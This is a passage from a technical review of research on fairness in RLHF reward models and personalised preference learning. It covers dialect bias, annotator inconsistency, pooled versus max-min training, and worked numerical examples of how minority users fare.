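In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used the same American polls as Santurkar and colleagues, but tested seven open reward models instead of assistants. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 questions. Elle converted the scores into percentages, with higher scores giving larger percentages, and compared these with the percentage of each demographic group that gave each answer.

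Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the reward model. But the groups tended to fall in a similar order when ranked by how closely each model matched them, with people from the American South and people with less formal education matched best. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.3 for ethnic groups, and on PRISM data it ranged from 0.08 to 0.66, depending on the attribute.

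These rankings may not mean that the models favour anyone's opinions. A reward model that cannot distinguish between the possible answers gives them similar scores, which become nearly equal percentages, so it seems closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. This may apply to some of the seven models. In another of Elle's tests, each model scored a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence, and three of the models showed little preference among them. UltraRM, which did better on several of the tests, consistently favoured the stereotype.

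Elle also tried to steer the reward models by stating a group in the prompt, for example with "I was born as a female" or an instruction to answer as a woman. None of the three wordings reliably brought a model's scores closer to the group's opinions, and most models matched the groups better without them. The tests date from 2024, and newer reward models may respond differently. But developers should not assume that giving a reward model a user's demographic details will help it predict that user's preferences.

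### Dialect

A reward model may also make more mistakes on less familiar ways of writing. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the US and Canada. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, from a standard test of reward models and converted all the text from mainstream English into African American Language, using rules that speakers of it had checked.

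All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the conversion. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points, averaged 4, and was statistically significant for 12 models. Some errors concern safety. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly preferred a refusal, but after the conversion it preferred an answer that supplied the PIN.

The experiment used the test's original labels to decide which answer was better, so it measures whether a reward model's choices stay the same when the dialect changes, not whether they match what speakers of the new dialect want.

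Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that each model gave to two versions of the same text. When the African American version came from the automatic conversion, all 17 models gave higher scores to the mainstream English version. But for 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written, most based on tweets, only six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, while nine scored the African American version higher.

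One likely explanation is that the models partly penalised awkward phrasing, since students who spoke African American Language rated text from one of the conversion methods at only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. If so, some of the 4-point drop in accuracy may also come from the conversion. The human-written texts are an imperfect check, though, because the models scored them without the prompt that reward models normally receive.

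Mire and colleagues found that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English even when the prompt is in African American Language. Whether this is unfair depends on the user, because some speakers might welcome a reply in their own dialect while others might find it patronising.

### When people contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people's choices and ratings often do not reveal settled preferences, although all of the comparisons with them assume that they do. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same participant had rated, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

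Researchers found similar problems in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

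Some of this variation is meaningful. A PRISM participant rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. They may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second, and both reactions are reasonable.

Inconsistent ratings can create an apparent gap between two groups even when a reward model predicts their settled preferences equally well. Suppose the model correctly predicts 70% of each group's settled preferences. If one group's recorded choices match its settled preferences 95% of the time, the model's predictions will match 68% of those choices. If the other group's choices match only 85% of the time, the figure will be 64%. This 4-point gap is as large as many of those that Li and colleagues found.

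People who rate consistently may still be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. If both give stable ratings, a developer may treat their disagreement as a difference in values and personalise the assistant when the annotators needed clearer instructions.

### Whom filtering would remove

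Discarding inconsistent annotators can change which requests are classified as harmful, as well as reduce noise. Ghafouri and colleagues measured each PluriHarms annotator's consistency by dividing the variation in their ratings within a type of harm by the variation in random selections of their ratings. They then simulated panels of five annotators and recorded whether the majority considered each request harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority's classification for 18.6% of requests. Their results list 17 requests that flipped when only the more consistent half of annotators was used and 11 that flipped when only the less consistent half was used, so the 18.6% may combine the two.

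The more consistent half also rated harm 13 points higher on average. A developer who kept only their ratings would probably train a stricter model.

The measure may also penalise careful annotators, because requests about the same type of harm are not equally dangerous. If someone gives a low rating to a question about avoiding self-injury and a high rating to a request for self-injury methods, their ratings will vary more than those of someone who rates both at 90.

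If inconsistent annotators came mostly from certain groups, filtering them out would also widen representation gaps. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether race, gender, sexual orientation, age, education, income, politics or religion predicts inconsistency among 97 PluriHarms annotators. None had a clear effect. They conclude that inconsistency is not concentrated in particular demographic groups, though they cannot rule out small effects.

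Small effects could still matter if a filter removes many people. After accounting for the other characteristics, women's inconsistency ratio was 0.044 higher than that of other annotators. This difference may be due to chance, but it is about half the standard deviation across annotators (about 0.09). If it were real, the ratios followed a bell curve and the pool were half women and half men, removing the less consistent half of the pool would discard about 60% of the women and 40% of the men.

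Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how filtering changes each group's share of the pool, which would be the direct test. Their analysis of PluriHarms also omits disability and English proficiency, although people working in a second language may be especially likely to respond differently when a request is reworded.

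## What theory predicts about pooled and personalised preferences

Pooled training can serve a small group badly even when every annotator is consistent and every group supplies its full share of the comparisons. A worked example shows how this happens and what a personalised assistant must get right to do better.

Suppose 1,000 people each compare two replies to a bereaved user, one secular (A) and one religious (B). Of the 800 people in the demographic majority, 80% prefer A, compared with 30% of the 200 people in the minority.

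| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Minority | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Everyone | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

### One answer for everyone

Overall, 70% of people choose A, so the Bradley–Terry formula again puts A ahead by 0.85 points. A model fitted to the majority alone would put A ahead by 1.39 points, and one fitted to the minority alone would put B ahead by 0.85. If the assistant always gives the answer with the higher pooled score, 80% of the majority get the reply they prefer, but only 30% of the minority do.

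Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that the pooled estimate is further from a minority's preferences than from a majority's, and that its distance from the minority's preferences grows with the majority's share. Here the pooled figure of 70% is 10 points from the majority's 80% and 40 points from the minority's 30%. If the majority supplied 90% of the comparisons, the pooled figure would be 75%, 45 points from the minority's.

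How often the assistant gives A also depends on β, a parameter that limits how far training can move the assistant from its starting point. If it initially gives each answer half the time, the standard formula predicts that training with β at 1 will make it give A 70% of the time, and training with β at 0.1 will make it give A more than 99.9% of the time. With a low β, training can therefore turn a 70% preference into an answer that nearly everyone gets.

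Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive a minimum for what a group loses. They compare the pooled assistant with the best one a developer could train for that group alone, and score both by the group's own preferences. The difference is at least

c × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how much its preferences differ from other groups', and c depends on the model and the training settings. In the example ε is 0.5, so ε × (1 − η) is 0.4 for the minority and 0.1 for the majority. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it doesn't establish that the loss is large enough for anyone to notice. It also assumes that scores are a simple weighted sum of an answer's features, and if the groups agree, ε is zero and the minimum disappears.

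Recruiting more people from the minority may not change the result. If both groups had equal weight, the pooled preference for A would be 55%, and A would still win. The minority would need more than 60% of the weight for B to win. But if only 60% of the majority preferred A, equal weighting would lower the pooled preference for A from 54% to 45%, and B would win. Closing a representation gap therefore matters most when the majority is divided.

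### More than two answers, and stronger preferences

Li, Zhou and colleagues describe pooled training as majority voting, which is accurate when there are only two answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that with more than two, pooled training follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often it beats the others on average.

Majority rule and ranking by average win rate can disagree. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each alternative, so A's average win rate is 60%. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its average is 70% and it ranks first. Whether a minority gets its preferred answer can therefore depend on an answer that is nobody's first choice. Annotators who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences.

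Pooled training also gives little weight to how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a developer who can train only one assistant should average the scores that different types of user give each response, whereas pooled training averages their choices. Suppose 70% of people choose response A over response B three times out of four, and the other 30% choose A once in fifty. A gets 53% of all choices, so pooled training favours it. Measured in log-odds, however, A's score is 1.10 points higher than B's for the larger group and 3.89 lower for the smaller one, so B's average score is 0.40 higher.

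To calculate this average, the developer has to know which type of user made each choice, but many datasets do not record this. The method also treats consistent choices as strong preferences. If members of one group answer less consistently because the instructions are in their second language, their preferences will count for less.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Max-min training tries to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues choose the assistant π that maximises

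(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (distance between π and the starting model)

where each group's reward comes from a reward model for that group.

In the example, suppose the assistant gives A with probability q. It then satisfies a share 0.2 + 0.6q of the majority and 0.7 − 0.4q of the minority. Both shares are 50% when q is 0.5, and any other value leaves one group below 50%. Compared with pooled training, setting q to 0.5 raises the minority's share by 20 points, lowers the majority's by 30, and reduces the share of all users satisfied from 70% to 50%.

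This result depends on the assistant choosing at random. If it had to give everyone the same reply every time, max-min would still select A, because A satisfies 30% of its worst-off group and B satisfies only 20%. Random choice satisfies the groups equally, but it leaves to chance whether each bereaved user gets a religious or secular reply.

The developer also has to know the groups or discover them. To discover them, Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models, assign each annotator to the one that best fits their choices, refit each model to the people assigned to it, and repeat. They then train the assistant in steps, each time improving it for the group with the lowest reward. The developer has to decide in advance how many groups to use.

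A more basic difficulty is that max-min compares reward levels between groups, but only differences between Bradley–Terry scores within a group are meaningful. Adding a constant to one group's scores could change which group appears worst off. The worked example avoids this problem by counting satisfied people. A developer who uses raw scores needs another reason to believe they are comparable between groups.

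Small groups also provide few comparisons for training a separate reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, report that max-min training performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority, and propose learning the traits that groups share. For example, two groups that disagree about religion may both want short, kind replies, and a developer can learn that preference from both groups' data.

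### Scores that depend on the user

A personalised reward model replaces the score r(x, y) with r(x, y, u), where u is information about the user. Li, Zhou and colleagues train one by minimising the average of

−[α log σ(r(x, y₁, u) − r(x, y₂, u)) + (1 − α) log σ(r(x, y₁, u₀) − r(x, y₂, u₀))]

y₁ is the answer the person chose and y₂ the one they rejected. The first part fits the scores for that user. The second fits the same choice with the user's information left blank (u₀), which produces generic scores for people the system has no information about. α, between 0 and 1, controls the balance between the two parts, and at 0 only the pooled training remains.

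If u states the user's group, the model can learn that A leads by 1.39 points for the majority and B leads by 0.85 for the minority. An assistant that follows these scores satisfies 80% of the majority and 70% of the minority. A newcomer still gets A, because the generic scores put it ahead by 0.85. Most minority users therefore don't get the response they prefer until the system learns something about them, whereas most majority users get theirs from the first conversation.

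If u identifies the individual, the assistant could in principle satisfy everyone, but only if each person has a fixed preference. The majority's 80% might instead mean that each of its members wants A on 80% of occasions. In that case, even a perfect record of a member's past choices would not let the assistant satisfy that person more than 80% of the time, unless it could also tell what made each occasion different.

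The last step of training may still favour the majority. In a common method called GRPO, the assistant writes several answers to a prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the batch's average. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this weakens the influence of people who are hard to please. A score of 0.4 is good from a group that usually gives 0.3, but looks poor when compared with scores from a group that usually gives 0.8. Their method compares each answer with the past scores of the user's own group, which requires knowing the group during training.

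Their explanation is less convincing for the standard form of GRPO, where every answer in a batch responds to the same prompt for the same user, so groups with different score levels never have their scores averaged together. Common preferences would still dominate, but mainly because more prompts come from people who hold them.

### Recognising the user

Now suppose the system has to infer each user's group instead of being given it, and does so correctly for 95% of the majority but only 60% of the minority. It then satisfies 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77% of the majority and 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% of the minority.

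| What the assistant does | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | Everyone satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Gives A half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives A to the majority and B to the minority | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| Does the same, but recognises 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority | 77% | 54% | 72% |

Guessing helps the minority in this example because the default answer suits them so badly. The majority loses three points because the default already suited them and every wrong guess leaves them worse off.

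A developer who wants to satisfy as many people as possible should give B only when the chance that the user belongs to the minority exceeds 60%. Because only a fifth of users are in the minority, an identity cue such as a name or dialect justifies giving B only if it is more than six times as common in the minority as in the majority. Many cues probably differ less than that between the two groups.

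Adapting to groups would harm some people even if the assistant identified everyone's group correctly. Pooled training gave all 200 minority members the secular reply, which 60 of them prefer. An assistant that adapts to the group label gives all 200 the religious reply instead. The group's satisfaction rises from 30% to 70% because 140 people gain and 60 lose. Those 60 might also find the reply insulting, since the assistant assumed they were religious because of their group.

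The system could ignore groups and infer each person's preference from signals such as ratings and rephrased questions. Suppose each signal is independently right 70% of the time and the system follows the majority. It is then right 78% of the time with 3 signals and 92% with 11. People who use the system less give it fewer signals, so it serves them worse. If one group uses it less than another, it will serve that group worse too, even though it treats every signal alike.

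These figures assume that the signals are independent and that the system interprets everyone's signals equally well. Eleven ratings from one bad afternoon may all contain the same error, in which case they are hardly better than one. If the system often misunderstands how a group writes, so that signals from its members are right only 60% of the time, 11 signals give 75% accuracy, which is less than other people get from three.

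### Borrowing from similar users

A system with few signals about someone can use what it has learned from other people. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe two ways to do this, representing each user either by numbers that everyone shares plus a personal adjustment, or as a mixture of a few typical users. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, similarly treat a person's scores as a weighted sum of shared base scores, and estimate the weights from only ten of the person's responses.

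Borrowing helps people with common tastes more than people with rare ones. In the example, 70% of all users prefer A, and each signal about a person is right 70% of the time, so knowing that most people prefer A counts the same as one more signal for A. After two signals about a person, the system should give B only if both point to B.

| | People who prefer A get it | People who prefer B get it | Everyone |
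|---|---|---|---|
| Two signals, no borrowing (ties decided by chance) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Two signals, with borrowing | 91% | 49% | 78% |
| Ten signals, with borrowing | 95% | 85% | 92% |

Borrowing raises average accuracy by 8 points, so a developer who looks only at the average will adopt it. But it lowers accuracy by 21 points for people who prefer B. Most of this harm fades as the system learns more about each person, so it mainly affects people with unusual tastes who are new to the system or use it only occasionally.

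The harm can last if the shared components can't represent a rare preference. For example, a model can't represent a religious user as a mixture of typical users who all want secular replies. Li, Zhou and colleagues simulated ten annotators, three who preferred short summaries and seven who preferred long ones. A model with two typical users predicted the choices of the three only 51% of the time, compared with 95% for a model with five. Two typical users should have been enough to represent two preferences, so training may have failed to find them.

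### Rare preferences and demographic groups

People whose preferences are rare in the data are a preference minority, whatever their demographic group. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAFO* that unfairness in personalised reward models follows the rarity of a person's preferences and need not follow a demographic label. They measure rarity by a support rate, which for one of their two datasets is the share of other users who would have chosen the same answer as a given user, averaged over that user's choices.

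The training loss adds up the errors on everyone's comparisons. Common preferences appear in more of those comparisons and point more consistently in one direction, so they have more influence on the parameters all users share. Telling the model who the user is allows it to learn a rare preference, but doesn't give it more examples of that preference. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, three personalised reward models were indeed less accurate for users with rarer preferences.

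In the worked example, 160 of the 300 people who prefer B belong to the demographic majority. Borrowing affects them in the same way as the other 140, and after two signals people in both groups who prefer B get it 49% of the time. A developer who gave special attention to the demographic minority would miss more than half of the people with the rarer preference.

But a demographic gap also appears, because B is more popular in the minority. After two signals with borrowing, 83% of the majority and 62% of the minority get the answer they prefer, even though the system never uses anyone's group. An audit that compares demographic groups would find this gap but would miss the 160 people in the majority who get poor results, because the majority's average is good.

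Zhao and colleagues do not test their contrast on demographic groups, because their simulated users have no age, ethnicity or country. Some harms can also affect a group whose preferences are the same as everyone else's. For example, if a reward model makes more mistakes on African American Language, people who speak it may get worse answers. The developer would then need to fix how the model handles the dialect, and more data about rare preferences would not help.

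### When using someone's information should help them

A minimum requirement for personalisation is that every group should do at least as well with its information used as without it. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, state this as a condition on models that predict medical outcomes. Let R_g(h₀) be the error rate for group g under a generic model that does not use group information, and R_g(h_g) the error rate when the model uses the group's own label. The group gain must not be negative for any group:

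R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0

They add that no group should do better by claiming to be another one:

R_g(h_g′) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0 for every other group g′

If either condition fails, some people have a reason to withhold their information or lie about it.

Personalising a model can reduce its average error while increasing the error for some groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model to detect sleep apnoea in 1,152 patients, and adding age and sex reduced its overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. But the error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

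One cause is a model too simple to represent how characteristics combine. Suriyakumar and colleagues construct an example in which young men and old women have a condition, but young women and old men do not. A model that adds one adjustment for being young and another for being female can get three of the four groups right, but then wrongly predicts the condition for every young woman. Large language models can represent such combinations, but they may have had too few examples to learn them, or may apply a stereotype about each characteristic separately.

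A model meets the first condition on its training data if it does as well for each group as a model designed for that group. How well it does on new people also depends on having enough data from every group. If the model still does worse for a group, the developer can give that group's members the generic model.

In the worked example, errors in recognition break the condition for the majority, whose satisfaction falls from 80% to 77% even though average satisfaction rises. An assistant that gave A by default, and B only to people who asked for religious replies, would harm nobody if those requests reflected what they wanted.

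The condition applies to groups, so it can hold even when some individuals end up worse off. In the example, perfect group labels satisfy it even though the 60 minority members no longer get the reply they prefer. The condition also sets no limit on the gap between groups. Applying it to an assistant requires someone to decide first what counts as doing better, whereas a medical prediction is either right or wrong.

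### How poor service can shrink a group

People who are badly served may leave, and their departure changes the data for the next round of training. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this loop with a simple equation:

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

The share who stay falls as a group's average error rises.

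In the worked example, suppose 800 majority and 200 minority users arrive each month, and the share of each group that stays each month equals the share satisfied. With pooled training, the majority eventually levels off at 4,000 users and the minority at 286. The minority is then only about 7% of users, though still a fifth of newcomers. This shift raises the pooled preference for A from 70% to 77%. Answering each group separately would leave the minority at 14% of users. Max-min training would keep it at 20%, but the service would have 2,000 users, compared with about 4,300 under pooled training.

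The loop does not make the minority's answers worse here, because the assistant already gives A every time. It can do more harm when the assistant's answers can still shift gradually. Suppose half of users want short answers and half want long ones, and the assistant gives medium-length answers. If by chance more users who want long answers leave than users who want short ones, the next round of training shortens the answers slightly. More of the users who want long answers then leave, and the next round shortens the answers again.

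Hashimoto and colleagues prove that even a perfectly equal start is unstable if improving the service for one group makes it enough worse for another, and if people leave readily enough when their service gets worse. In one of their simulations, two groups of equal size began with similar, high accuracy, but after 500 rounds one group had almost disappeared from the data.

Their remedy is to give more weight to the examples with the largest errors. This does not require group labels, but the developer has to assume a minimum size for the smallest group. The method also gives more weight to mistakes in the data, because an annotator who rated at random can look like a member of a badly served minority.

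Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the remedy on an autocomplete system. Each participant copied tweets in either African American English or standard American English, then reported whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the number of users would change, and estimated that the remedy would raise user retention in the African American English group from 70% to 85%. People may not act as they say they would, and the participants did not necessarily speak the dialect they copied.

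The loop occurs only if dissatisfied people use the assistant less and the developer trains on data from those who remain. Someone whose employer requires an assistant can't easily leave. If the developer hired annotators to fixed quotas, losing users wouldn't change the preference data.

Personalisation creates a similar loop within each account, where good service encourages use, and more use gives the system more signals. In a teaching example from Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a 10% advantage in service quality could grow to 40% after 15 rounds. The example assumes that quality grows more than proportionally with data, but it often grows less than proportionally. In the vote among signals, the second and third signals each add about 4 points of accuracy on average, while the next eight each add less than 2. An occasional user who stays would therefore gradually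 catch up.

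## Training experiments with personalised and group-aware methods

Researchers have tested some of these predictions by training reward models and assistants for users with known preferences. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three preference datasets.

### Eight methods and one unusual user

Only one of the collections, Reddit TL;DR, records the choices of real people, who compared summaries of Reddit posts for OpenAI. Dong and colleagues used data from the five most active annotators. P-SOUPS contains six artificial users with opposing preferences for style, expertise and amount of information. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models in place of people, and records which answers each one scores higher. One of these, User 8, agrees with the majority's choice only 33% of the time. Random choices would agree about half the time, so User 8's choices are not random and often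 go against the majority's.

Two of the eight methods, an existing reward model with no further training and a pooled model, ignore who is choosing. The simplest personalised method trains a separate reward model on each user's choices. Another trains one model for everyone and puts the user's ID in front of the prompt. A retrieval method shows a language model three of the user's past choices on similar questions. Variational preference learning (VPL) compresses a user's choices into hidden numbers. Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains an extra module to predict preferences from a few examples. The last method, by Li, Zhou and colleagues, learns user-specific and generic scores together and is called the shared personalised model below.

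The table shows how often three of the methods predicted the choices of the users in Personal-LLM.

| | Pooled model | Separate model for each user | Shared personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 8 | 35% | 71% | 57% |
| Worst-served of the other seven | 58% | 73% | 83% |
| Best-served user | 86% | 89% | 95% |
| Average of all eight | 72% | 81% | 84% |

Separate models preserved User 8's preferences, while the shared model only partly preserved them. A developer who looked only at the average would still pick the shared model. Dong and colleagues mark the shared model as fair to minority users in their summary table, but call it only a partial success in the text. The description in the text is more accurate, since the shared model's 57% for User 8 is not much better than guessing.

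A better argument for the shared model is that no user did worse under it than under pooled training. Separate models were less accurate than the pooled one for User 2 (80% instead of 82%) and User 3 (77% instead of 82%), perhaps because each was trained on only one user's data. So the shared model meets the condition that personalisation should leave nobody worse off. The separate models narrowly miss it, although they work much better for User 8.

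GPO did best of all for User 8, at 81%, but predicted fewer than half of the choices of Users 2 and 7. VPL's accuracy matched the pooled model's for all eight users, to the nearest percentage point, so it apparently learned nothing about them as individuals.

GPO also worked well for new users. With only 30 comparisons from each new user, it predicted 83% of their choices, close to the 85% that separate models reached with full data. This would help people who use an assistant only occasionally. But the pooled model already predicted 74% of the new users' choices, so on average their tastes were much more typical than User 8's.

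Personalisation made little difference for the real annotators. With all the training data, the pooled model correctly predicted 64% of their choices, separate models 62%, and the shared personalised model 68%. The five annotators agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time, which left little to personalise. They were also judging summaries for the same project, so they may have agreed more than five ordinary users would about everyday requests.

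### Losses in safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues warn that personalisation can lower scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. They started with a reward model that picked the better answer for 92% of safety questions and 84% of reasoning questions, then trained it further on users' preferences.

| Training data | Safety, pooled | Safety, separate models | Reasoning, pooled | Reasoning, separate models |
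|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |
| Personal-LLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |

The pooled model lost more than the separate models on every dataset, so most of the loss that Dong and colleagues call a "personalization tax" seems to come from further training on these preferences, whether or not the training is personalised. The loss was greatest on P-SOUPS, where users' preferences conflict so much that the pooled model predicted only 49% of their choices.

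The loss could still be unfair, because these figures are averages and don't show whether User 8's model became less safe than the others. A model probably has to change more to suit someone with unusual tastes, so it may lose more of what it had learned about safety.

### Measuring how evenly a model serves users

Researchers need a way to summarise such differences when there are thousands of users. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, adapt measures that economists use for income inequality. They first calculate E_u, the error rate for each user u, and then measure how much it varies. The best known of these measures is the Gini coefficient:

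Gini = (sum of |E_u − E_v| over all pairs of users) / (2 × n² × average error)

n is the number of users, and the sum counts each pair in both directions. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same error rate. For two users with error rates of 10% and 40%, the sum is 60 points and the average error is 25%, so the coefficient is 60 / (2 × 4 × 25), or 0.30. The Kuznets ratio divides the errors of the worst-served users by those of the best-served, which gives 4 in this case.

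Suppose a developer can replace this model with one that serves both users better, or with one that serves the first user as badly as the second.

| | Error rates | Gap | Gini of errors | Gini of accuracies | Kuznets ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% and 40% | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Better for both users | 2% and 20% | 18 points | 0.41 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Worse for the first user | 40% and 40% | 0 points | 0 | 0 | 1 |

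The model that helps nobody scores better on all of these measures. The measures give conflicting results for the model that helps both users. The gap narrows, but the Gini coefficient of errors rises because the first user's errors fell by a larger proportion. The coefficient falls if the developer calculates it from accuracies, as Zhao and colleagues do.

This disagreement also affects the results for Personal-LLM. Replacing the pooled model with the shared personalised one lowers the Gini coefficient of the eight users' accuracies from 0.11 to 0.06, but raises the coefficient of their errors from 0.29 to 0.30. Separate models have the lowest coefficients, 0.05 for accuracies and 0.19 for errors.

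The Atkinson index needs even more care. Raising its parameter, ε, gives more weight to the lowest values. When economists apply the index to incomes, a high ε emphasises the poor. Gowaikar and colleagues apply it to errors, which are lowest for the users the model serves best. A developer who raised ε to protect the worst-served users would instead give more weight to the best-served ones.

Gowaikar and colleagues also propose reporting the average error across users and the highest error for any user. In the two-user example, both are lower for the model that is better for everyone.

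### Training that keeps preferences apart

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed and one technical. Their method, PA-RLHF, clusters raters by the kind of answer they chose and trains a reward model for each cluster. Accuracy rose from 46.9% with pooled training to 67.9%, with gains for all three groups, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

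The baseline is suspiciously weak, since guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time. Gopinadh and colleagues also describe one group as the majority, although all three were the same size, so the experiment doesn't test what happens to a small group. They held back a quarter of the raters for testing. If these were evenly divided among the groups, each group had about 80 test comparisons, and the accuracy measured for it is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, which is more than the gap narrowed.

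PAFO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, also trains specialised models but combines them into one. It starts with a personalised model trained on everyone's choices, then trains a copy further on the minority's choices alone. In a simulation based on Personal-LLM, this copy predicted 87% of the minority's choices, up from 70%, but its accuracy for the majority fell from 89% to 74%. PAFO therefore trains a final model to reproduce the copy's score differences for minority users and the original model's for everyone else. PAFO needs group labels only during training.

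Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated populations. In one, a version of Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose choices match those of the fewest other users. In the other, called DSP, 60% of users prefer an academic style and 25% a business style, while three other styles have 5% each.

| Accuracy | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
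|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Shared personalised model | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| The same, with extra weight on minority users | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Ordinary personalisation produces most of the minority's gain, and simply giving minority users more weight produces much of the rest. On Personal-LLM, PAFO's lead over extra weighting amounts to five of the minority's 300 test comparisons.

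In the DSP results, both groups did better with PAFO than with extra weighting, even though PAFO left a larger gap between them (4.25 points, compared with 3.65). Choosing the method with the smallest gap would therefore have led to worse results for both groups.

GPO was the most accurate method for User 8 in the comparison by Dong and colleagues, but the least accurate for the minority in this version of Personal-LLM. It correctly predicted 34% of the minority's choices, compared with 57% for the pooled model. The two teams used different base models, and Zhao and colleagues had only 20 training choices per user. A method's success with one simulated population is weak evidence of how well it will work for minorities in another.

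### Changing the last step, or sharing what groups have in common

Wang and colleagues at Apple tested P-GRPO, their version of GRPO that compares each answer with past scores from the user's own group. They used film histories from about 6,000 users of the recommendation site MovieLens and sorted the users into groups with similar profiles. The model had to pick from a short list the film that a user watched next.

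| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

VPL and P-GRPO have nearly the same average accuracy, but VPL's gap is twice as large. But P-GRPO narrowed the gap by only 1.2 points compared with standard GRPO, so it mainly improved the average. The experiment is one of the few that use real people's behaviour, though picking a film is a much simpler task than answering an open-ended question.

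SharedRep-RLHF, the version of max-min training that Mukherjee and colleagues propose for small groups, describes each group's reward parameters as a mixture of common traits:

θ_g = B × w_g

B holds the traits, which the system learns from everyone's data, and w_g holds the weight that group g gives to each trait. The system then only has to learn a few weights from a small group's data.

Mukherjee and colleagues simulated a majority and a minority whose preferences partly overlapped. When the model wrote film reviews, the majority wanted them short, and the minority wanted them positive and, to a lesser extent, short. In maths problems, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed explanations. The table gives the minority's average score for the answers it received. A model trained on the groups' true preferences scored 0.81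 for reviews and 0.42 for maths.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, max-min | SharedRep, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Mukherjee and colleagues describe their method as consistently better, but on the maths task it was worse when the minority supplied at least 15% of the data. Perhaps a larger minority has enough data to learn from, and the shared traits then pull its scores towards the majority's. Chance may also play a part, since max-min training did better on maths with a 1% minority than with a 5% or 10% one, which is hard to explain by the amount of data. The table also does not show whether the minority's gains made results worse for the majority.

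### Groups that share a taste and groups that share an attribute

Most of these experiments make group-aware training look easier than it would be with demographic groups. The researchers usually group users by taste, so a user's group almost determines what they want. Wang and colleagues went furthest in a test where the model wrote book reviews, grouping reviewers by the star rating each had given.

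Members of a demographic group disagree much more than people grouped by a shared preference, so a label such as age or ethnicity is a noisier guide to what they prefer. Wang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the MovieLens cluster labels with random ones. P-GRPO's advantage over standard GRPO gradually shrank, and it disappeared when all the labels were random. A method that works well for people who like short answers may therefore do little for women or for people over 55.

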